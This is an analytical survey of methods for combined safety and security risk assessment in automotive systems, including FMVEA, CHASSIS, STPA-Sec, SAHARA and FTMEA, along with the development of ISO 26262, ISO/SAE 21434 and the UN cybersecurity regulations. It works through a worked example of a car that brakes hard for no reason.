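If engineers sorted the table by attack score alone, they would deal with stolen credentials before an attack that could wreck the test stand, so they have to keep the severity beside the score. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a final step in which engineers multiply the severity by the score to get a risk number. The example in the 2014 paper does not include this step. If it did, Braband's objection to multiplying ordinal ratings would apply.

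The same objection applies to adding the scores. Suppose engineers numbered low, medium and high capabilities as 1, 4 and 5. The order would stay the same, but the hacker's total would rise to 5 while the insider's stayed at 4, so the hacker would rank as the more likely attacker. The scores can help a team explain its judgements, but a difference of one point means very little.

### What FMVEA can miss

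Schmittner and colleagues admit that FMVEA, like FMEA, examines only single causes, so engineers can overlook an attack that proceeds in stages. They rate stolen credentials as insignificant, the lowest severity in their example, because the theft causes no immediate harm. Yet they note that an attacker could use the credentials to get into a measurement device. If the device does not enforce the rule that only the operator panel can change the configuration, the theft could lead to the same damage as the entry rated most severe.

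They suggest combining FMVEA with trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. In one method that Chockalingam and colleagues describe, engineers attach an attack tree wherever an attack could cause the same event as a failure. A combination made up only of failures gets a probability, one made up only of attacks gets a rating, and a mixed one keeps both, which is less misleading than forcing them into a single number. More recently, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues have worked on such trees for cars in *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel*.

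FMVEA's attack scores are also not calibrated against failure rates, so engineers cannot tell whether an attack that scores 8 is more or less likely than a sensor failure with a known rate. In 2014 little data existed for calibrating them. The paper cites an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro set up three decoys, including a fake water supply system, and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. The authors advise against using such results as valid numbers for quantitative analysis. Attacks on decoys show that attacks are attempted, but not how often they would succeed against a well-protected plant.

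The scoring also covers only human attackers and leaves out viruses, even though the paper's introduction cites Stuxnet, malicious software designed to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, as a reason for combined analysis.

### CHASSIS and the 2015 case study

FMVEA needs a list of components, but many safety and security requirements are developed before such a list exists. Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems (CHASSIS), introduced in 2012, starts from what people will do with the system. Raspotnig, Karpati and Opdahl describe an industrial evaluation of the method in *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*.

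Engineers first draw use cases, which show the users and what the system does for them, and sequence diagrams, which show the order of the messages. They then apply guidewords from hazard and operability studies, an older safety technique, to find how each use could go wrong. If the use case is "the manufacturer updates a parked car", the guideword "early" might suggest that installation begins while the car is only stopped at a red light, and "other than" that someone else sent the software. Engineers describe these misuse cases in words, draw the sequence of each failure or attack, and derive requirements from them.

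CHASSIS also includes discussions to resolve conflicts between safety and security measures, which matters because Schoitsch's argument depends on such conflicts. In an FMVEA of a platoon, a forged message and a lost message would appear as two rows. Rejecting every doubtful message helps against forged messages but worsens the problem of lost ones, and FMVEA does not require engineers to compare the remedies for the two rows.

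In *A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS*, Schmittner, Ma, Schoitsch and Gruber (2015) compared the two methods on an automotive system. According to Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, the comparison covered six criteria, including the level of abstraction, whether repeated analyses give comparable results, and how well each method supports risk ratings.

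The study found that engineers can use CHASSIS when they know little about the system, but for FMVEA they need to know at least its elements and the connections between them. CHASSIS can include risks that do not come directly from the system model, but it relies heavily on the experts taking part, and a different group might reach different results. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) summarises the case study as recommending CHASSIS for early work and FMVEA for later phases.

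This seems to contradict the 2014 paper, which recommends FMVEA for the early design phases. The two are compatible if engineers use CHASSIS while they are still deciding what the system should do, and move to FMVEA once they have a rough design.

In an article for *ERCIM News*, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, including Schoitsch, recommend repeating the analysis by modelling threats in every phase of development. In the concept phase this produces broad requirements, and in operation it helps engineers choose targets for penetration testing. They also propose keeping a catalogue of threats and countermeasures that later projects can reuse.

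Doing all this by hand takes a lot of work, and Schoitsch's colleagues at AIT later automated part of it with a tool, ThreatGet. Engineers draw a model of the system, and the tool checks it against a catalogue of threat rules. Repeating the analysis after a design change then takes less work, but the tool can find only threats covered by its rules, in the parts of the system included in the model.

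### Starting from hazards or from control

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), from Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL, presents a security-aware hazard analysis for cars. It begins with an ordinary hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the step in ISO 26262 that rates vehicle hazards. Engineers then use STRIDE to find attacks and rate each one by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical the threat is. From these ratings they derive a security level, which differs from the SL of IEC 62443. Only threats with a criticality above 2 go back into the safety analysis.

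This filter saves safety engineers from studying every possible theft of data. It also depends heavily on the criticality rating, because if a security engineer underestimates the physical effect of an attack, the safety engineers may never see it.

STPA-Sec analyses how a system is controlled. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, in which engineers first decide which losses are unacceptable. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and look for commands that could lead to a loss. A controller can create danger by failing to give a command, giving one when it should not, giving it at the wrong time, or ending it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for the causes, which may include attacks. This can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed, such as the Williston crash.

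STPA-Sec is weaker on confidentiality. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) points out that engineers may overlook security problems that do not affect safety. Torkildson and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding "loss of information" to their list of unacceptable losses. They found some threats this way, but warn that a weakness such as badly encrypted storage may still be missed if it does not affect any variable in the control model.

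Their study applied FMVEA, STPA with STPA-Sec, and CHASSIS, in that order, to a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. FMVEA took 55 hours, STPA with STPA-Sec took 105, and CHASSIS took 82.5. The two slower methods helped them find more hazards, especially those that arise from interactions between components or from the order of operations. FMVEA mostly revealed failures and attacks affecting single components.

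The hours do not fairly measure efficiency, because the FMVEA concentrated on one onboard computer and the other two analyses covered more. STPA's total also includes 23 hours on activities that dealt with countermeasures, and CHASSIS's includes 15, while FMVEA's list has no such activity. Without those hours, CHASSIS took only 12.5 hours longer than FMVEA. The researchers concluded that none of the three methods would be enough for a system that learns, which would need continuous verification as it changed.

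Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, applied all four methods to a platoon whose leader receives a speed limit from roadside equipment and passes it on. They reached these judgements:

| Method | Starts from | Effort | Repeatability | Rates risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Components | Low | High | Yes |
| SAHARA | Functions | Medium | High | Yes |
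| CHASSIS | Use cases | Medium | Low | No |
| STPA-Sec | Accidents and losses | High | Low | No |

The ratings for repeatability are opinions, because the study did not have several teams repeat the same analysis. Torkildson and colleagues thought different people would get comparable results with STPA, while Cioroaica and colleagues expected its results to vary the most. An experiment with a few independent teams could settle this, and would be worth doing because a manufacturer that relies on an analysis needs to know whether another competent team would have found the same dangers.

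### Cybersafety against CHASSIS

In *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, Lee and Madnick (2021) compared CHASSIS with "cybersafety", an MIT method related to STPA-Sec. Their case was remote software updates for a fleet of self-driving taxis. The cybersafety analysis covered the control centre, the software suppliers and the fleet's management as well as the cars. It identified 15 unsafe or insecure control actions, such as failing to install an update when a car has a known vulnerability.

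In Lee and Madnick's main comparison, cybersafety produced 48 requirements and CHASSIS 23, although the text elsewhere gives 44 for cybersafety. The gap was widest for the fleet's IT infrastructure, with 14 requirements against 4, and narrow for the vehicle's design, with 13 against 10. CHASSIS produced some requirements that cybersafety did not, including protection against staff sending the wrong update by mistake. Lee and Madnick suggest using CHASSIS after cybersafety to work out detailed defences.

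They then checked both lists against the Jeep hack. The Cybersafety list had at least one relevant countermeasure for each of seven weaknesses, while the CHASSIS list had none for three of them, including the shared network that linked the entertainment system to the brakes.

This result is weaker evidence for cybersafety than it appears. Madnick helped develop cybersafety, and the researchers used the method itself to identify the seven weaknesses. The Jeep hack was already public when they began, so the check does not show that either method would have predicted it. A longer list of requirements may simply include more general advice, such as training staff.

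The analysis also seems to miss Schoitsch's main worry about updates. The published table of control actions lists stopping a car's update too soon as "not applicable", even though an installation that stops halfway could leave the car without a working brake controller. A systematic method can prompt engineers to consider this case, but they still have to recognise the danger.

### Correlating failures and threats

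In a paper from Bosch, *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026) try to quantify how safety and security measures affect each other. They start from the risk priority number used in many FMEAs, which engineers calculate by rating severity *S*, occurrence *O* and detection *D* from 1 to 10 and multiplying the ratings. A high *D* means that a problem is hard to detect.

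The paper adds correlation factors from −1 to 1. A positive factor means that a measure from one field helps the other, and a negative factor means that it does harm. The corrected detection rating is

*D*′ = ⌊*D* − *D* × Σ*C*⌋,

where Σ*C* is the sum of the relevant factors and the rounded-down result must stay between 1 and 10. Occurrence has a similar correction. If *D* is 8 and the factors add up to 0.5, *D*′ is 4 and the risk priority number halves.

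The case study concerns a register in a car's sensor chip that stores calibration settings. A wrong setting could give the car false sensor data and, for example, make it brake for no reason. A lock that keeps attackers from changing the register also prevents accidental changes, so the authors lower the risk number for that failure and for another that the security measure partly covers. They argue that this spares engineers from adding unnecessary safety measures.

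The idea is useful because negative factors could record the conflicts that FMVEA relies on engineers to notice. But there is little evidence for it. The abstract says that experiments with injected faults and attacks validated the factors, while the conclusion says that the factors are based on an analysis of the circuit's structure and leaves a comparison with dynamic simulations for later.

The formula is also biased towards optimism because it rounds down. If *D* is 7, a benefit of 0.01 gives 6.93, which becomes 6. A harm ten times as large, with a factor of −0.1, gives 7.7, which becomes 7, so the harm disappears from the result. Rounding up would be safer, since an engineer may use the lower number to justify leaving out a safety measure.

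## Road-vehicle standards for safety and cybersecurity

Engineers can analyse failures and attacks together, but a carmaker has little reason to pay for this unless a standard or an approval authority requires it. The first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011 and 2012, did not require joint analysis. In *The Need for Safety and Cyber-Security Co-engineering and Standardization*, Schoitsch and his colleagues Schmittner, Ma and Gruber pointed out three gaps in that edition.

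ISO 26262 applies to "items", which are systems or combinations of systems that perform a vehicle function, such as emergency braking. Engineers look for malfunctions in the item and presume that every other system works correctly. They consider foreseeable misuse by a reckless driver, but not attacks by a hacker. They trace the effects of a failure into other items, but only within the vehicle. All three limits exclude a forged message from roadside equipment, because it comes from another system, its sender is malicious, and it originates outside the vehicle.

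The four authors also complained that the existing standards were fragmented, and that each tended to assume that another one covered its blind spots.

### The Austrian proposal

On 29 and 30 January 2015 the committee for ISO 26262 met in Berlin to work on the second edition. The Austrian proposal, which the four had drafted, asked for five things:

1. Engineers should treat cybersecurity as a risk factor in the hazard and risk analysis.
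2. They should implement security measures where necessary, and the standard could recommend suitable security standards.
3. A consolidation phase should resolve conflicts between safety and security requirements.
4. Engineers should take the security concept into account when they validate the safety concept.
5. They should consider security throughout the safety life cycle.

Several countries, including Japan, Germany and France, reacted positively, and some already had a preferred model, such as the safety-first rule for nuclear plants. Others objected that an earlier meeting had decided to leave the subject out because safety experts lacked knowledge and experience of security.

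This was a poor reason to reject the first point. A safety engineer can ask what would happen if somebody broke into a car without knowing how to do it, and FMVEA lets engineers start with that question. The objection is stronger against the second and fourth points, which require someone to judge whether a security measure is good enough. The committee set up a small subgroup to reconsider the issue.

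By 2016, according to Schoitsch, a task group's contributions were in the draft of Part 2 (safety management) and Part 4 (system-level development). AIT belonged to the group that wrote the cybersecurity annex. The group wanted safety and security engineers to exchange information at set "interaction points", which Schmittner, Ma and colleagues saw as groundwork for a workflow with shared phases.

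### One process or two

Meanwhile, ISO had accepted two competing proposals for a cybersecurity standard, although it wanted only one. According to Schoitsch, the German proposal leaned towards an independent standard that did not consider the effect on safety. SAE's proposal built on its guidebook J3061, published in January 2016. It had a joint part for safety-related systems, which followed the ISO 26262 life cycle, and a separate part for matters such as privacy that do not affect safety.

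Austria voted to merge the two proposals and to develop the standard jointly with SAE, but wanted it to follow mainly SAE's direction. In its comment, Austria called safe vehicles the primary goal and accepted a stand-alone security process only for systems not relevant to safety. It also voted against German leadership and a first meeting in Munich, because it wanted the United States to lead. A year earlier, the Austrian authors had listed J3061, then unpublished, among the documents that neglected how safety and security interact, so their opinion of it had improved a good deal.

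The second edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2018, and its foreword lists "references to cyber security" among the main changes. According to *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Bramberger, Martin and colleagues, 2019), the edition includes an informative, and therefore optional, guideline on how functional safety may interact with cybersecurity. *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues) adds that the standard requires engineers to take this interdependence into account but gives little guidance on how to build a process around it.

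The cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, appeared separately in August 2021. It sets requirements for cybersecurity processes but does not prescribe any particular technology. This is the first edition, although in 2022 Schoitsch called it the second and looked ahead to a third.

Austria got the partnership with SAE, a mention of cybersecurity in ISO 26262, and a security standard that covers the whole life of a vehicle and includes injury as a possible form of damage. It did not get its main demand, a combined process for safety-related systems, and the consolidation phase did not become a binding step. A year after the new ISO 26262 was published, Bramberger and colleagues, including Schmittner, wrote that no standard provided a structured process for co-engineering. The outcome, two standards with advice on cooperation, is closer to the German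 proposal than to the Austrian vote.

That outcome has some merit. Many attacks on cars, such as theft of the car or its data, injure nobody, and a manufacturer can deal with them in the same process as the dangerous ones. Security risks can also grow after a car is sold. Bramberger and colleagues therefore expected ISO/SAE 21434 to require monitoring until the car is scrapped, and the Austrian vote had itself allowed for extra work after sale.

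### Braking without a reason

A car on a busy motorway might suddenly brake hard with nothing in front of it. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3), the exposure to the driving situation (E0 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3). A higher controllability class means that people can do less to prevent the accident.

The standard uses a table to turn the three classes into an ASIL, but adding the class numbers gives the same result if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

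| Who is driving | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver, who can override the brakes | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Automated system, with nobody ready to intervene | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The ratings in the first row are illustrative. Those in the second row come from *The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems* (Piątek, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Kraków about a "highway pilot" that drives the car on motorways.

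Losing the driver as a fallback raises the rating by one level in this example. A hazard that drivers could easily control, rated C1, would rise by two levels, from B to D. But the scale ends at D, and severity class S3 covers both a single death and a pile-up that kills twenty people. An ASIL therefore cannot reflect the danger that worried Schoitsch most, that many connected vehicles could fail together.

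### The same braking as an attack

In the TARA, engineers ask who could make the car brake and how. One threat Piątek describes is tampering with the object list, the highway pilot's record of what is around the car. If an attacker adds a nonexistent stationary lorry to the list, the car brakes for it.

Engineers first rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They consider financial loss, disruption and loss of privacy as well as injury. A crash at motorway speed can kill, so the impact is severe.

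They then rate how feasible the attack is. One way is to score five kinds of difficulty and add the points, a method for which ISO/SAE 21434 gives example tables. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. All the ratings below are illustrative.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to one month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
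| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 13 | 30 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |
| Risk value, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |

The risk values come from an example matrix that combines impact and feasibility. The standard also gives an example formula,

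*R* = 1 + *I* × *F*,

where *I* is 2 for a severe impact and *F* runs from 0 for very low feasibility to 2 for high. Without protection this gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as the matrix. With protection it gives 1, while the matrix gives 2. The matrix is the better guide in this case, because the formula would put a very difficult but deadly attack on the same level as a harmless one.

The time estimate matters far too much in this method. An attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time, but one that takes up to six months scores 17. Changing the estimate for an attack on the unprotected system from four weeks to five raises the total from 13 to 26 and lowers the risk value from 5 to 2, even though the system is no more secure.

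Piątek also reports that security controls cut the risk of three braking threats from 5 to 2. He assumed that breaking most of the controls would take more than six months and several experts. Those two assumptions together are worth 27 points, which alone is enough to rate an attack's feasibility as very low, so the result does not show that the controls work.

The rating can also change after the car is sold. If somebody publishes a tool that lets a layman carry out the attack in an afternoon, the total can fall to zero and the risk goes back to 5. The ASIL stays at D because it depends on the driving situation and the possible injuries.

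### What the two teams should tell each other

Bramberger and colleagues want engineers to do the HARA and the TARA in parallel but "interweaved". In the braking case, the safety team can give the security team its severity rating, so that both use the same estimate of how bad the crash would be.

The exposure rating should not carry over unchanged, because attackers choose when to attack. Piątek rates a collision with a solid object S3 and C3, the same as the hard braking, but the collision gets only ASIL A because its exposure is E1.

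The security team can also report another of Piątek's threats, in which an attacker blocks the object list and the car again brakes hard. If safety engineers have designed the car to brake sharply whenever it loses the list, an attacker can trigger the braking by jamming the data, without forging anything. A security filter that discards suspicious data could have the same effect, as with rejected messages in a platoon. The two teams therefore have to agree on what the car does without the list. For example, it might slow down gently in its lane, using whatever sensors remain trustworthy.

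Skoglund and colleagues propose eight points at which safety and security engineers should compare results. Four are in the design phase: when the engineers define the item, when they assess risks and set goals, when they draw up the functional concept, and when they work out the technical details. The other four concern test plans. The question of the missing object list comes up at the functional concept, where Skoglund and colleagues ask engineers to remove inconsistencies in how the system degrades.

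The researchers consider the eight points the minimum but had not tested whether these are enough. They suggest comparing the process with a looser one and a fully merged one, by throughput and total effort. The comparison should also count the conflicts each process misses, because otherwise teams may score well simply by communicating less.

### Braking without a fault

A car may also brake unnecessarily when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking it. For instance, its radar might mistake a strong reflection from a metal bridge for an obstacle. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

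The same braking can therefore fall under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434, depending on its cause. The causes can overlap. Somebody who alters a traffic sign to fool a car's camera is an attacker, but the attack exploits a limit of the camera. Piątek finds such sign spoofing highly feasible but excludes it as outside the system boundary and the scope of its cybersecurity mechanisms. Excluding it from one team's work may be reasonable, but the SOTIF engineers then need to know that it is their responsibility. Otherwise it becomes one of the blind spots the Austrian authors complained about.

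### A saving of 66.5%?

Piątek's thesis proposes a joint process called CyberSafety and reports that it could reduce development effort by up to 66.5%. The figure comes from a single case, the design of the highway pilot, and is the share of items in the design documents that served both safety and cybersecurity.

| Kind of item | Shared | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System elements | 45 | 45 | 100% |
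| Risk scenarios | 11 | 29 | 37.9% |
| Goals | 5 | 13 | 38.5% |
| Requirements | 76 | 119 | 63.9% |
| All items | 137 | 206 | 66.5% |

The thesis gives the percentages and some of the counts, and the remaining numbers can be calculated from these. About a third of the shared items are the parts of the system, which both teams would have to list anyway. Without them, the share falls to 57%.

More importantly, the share of common items overstates the share of work saved. Two separate teams would produce the 137 shared items twice and the other 69 once, or 343 items in all, while a joint team would produce 206. Even if every item took equally long and cooperation took no extra effort, the saving would be 137 out of 343, or 40%.

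The study shows that safety and security work overlapped heavily in this design, which makes some time saving plausible. However, nobody measured hours or had separate teams develop the same system for comparison. A requirement that affects both fields may also take longer to write, because two specialists have to agree on it.

The thesis also combines hazards and threats into a single score from 0 to 100. For safety functions, the hazard gets a weight of 0.8 and the threat 0.2. The hard-braking hazard alone contributes 53.5 points, so the score stays in the "moderate" band even if there is no threat. A manager with only this score could not tell a car that is well protected against attack from one that is nearly so. The method also multiplies ordinal ratings, as the draft that Braband criticised did.

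### Cybersecurity as a condition of approval

Carmakers in much of the world must now address cybersecurity. According to the security consultancy NCC Group (2025), UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates were adopted in June 2020. They apply in countries where an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system that covers risks from its suppliers, and then that it has assessed and dealt with the risks for each vehicle type. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. If an update could affect safety, the manufacturer must explain how the car will install it safely, and a failed installation must leave the car with its previous software or in a safe state. This covers much of what Schoitsch wanted for brake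 software. In the European Union, both regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

The regulations set the goals, and carmakers can use standards to show how they meet them. They can use ISO/SAE 21434 for Regulation 155 and ISO 24089, on software update engineering, for Regulation 156. Auditors also needed instructions, so a group led by Schmittner wrote ISO/PAS 5112 in parallel with ISO/SAE 21434. A second edition of ISO/PAS 5112 is in the approval phase, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*.

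A carmaker can meet both regulations with separate safety and security teams. Schoitsch's 2022 report describes how that year's EU rules for fully automated vehicles bring safety and security closer together. To approve an automated driving system, the authority looks at functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The manufacturer must also report safety-critical events on the road without delay. The rules cover vehicles operating in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking.

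### The next editions

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current while a third edition is in draft. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records that a twelve-week ballot on the draft began on 14 October 2026, so it runs until early January. British comments on the draft of Part 3, which contains the HARA, close on 7 December, according to BSI. In June, the working draft described in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* limited the scope to hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". If the final text keeps this wording, the standard will still not cover an attack as a hazard in its own right.

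The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is much further off. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, so the edition would appear in 2029 at the earliest. The working group, which Krzeszewski helps lead, decided to keep the scope and structure, so it does not plan to add Austria's combined process. The new edition will explain how a vehicle depends on external systems, but will leave those systems themselves to other standards, which it will reference.

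A smaller document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is meant to fill two gaps sooner. ISO/SAE 21434 had to be finished in time for Regulation 155, and these subjects were largely left for later. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes both. A cybersecurity assurance level sets how thoroughly engineers have to work, depending on the impact of an attack and the route it takes. This makes it the closest counterpart to an ASIL, although the working group has found it hard to define levels that suit every company in the supply chain. Targeted attack feasibility states how difficult an attack should be once the protection is in place. In the braking example, a carmaker could tell the supplier of the object list that the target feasibility is "very low".

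Wooderson expected the document to be published in early 2026. DIN, the German standards body, issued a draft in July (*Road vehicles*, 2026). BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles* still listed the document as awaiting approval in late November. The companion document on testing, ISO/SAE TR 8477, came out on 25 November.
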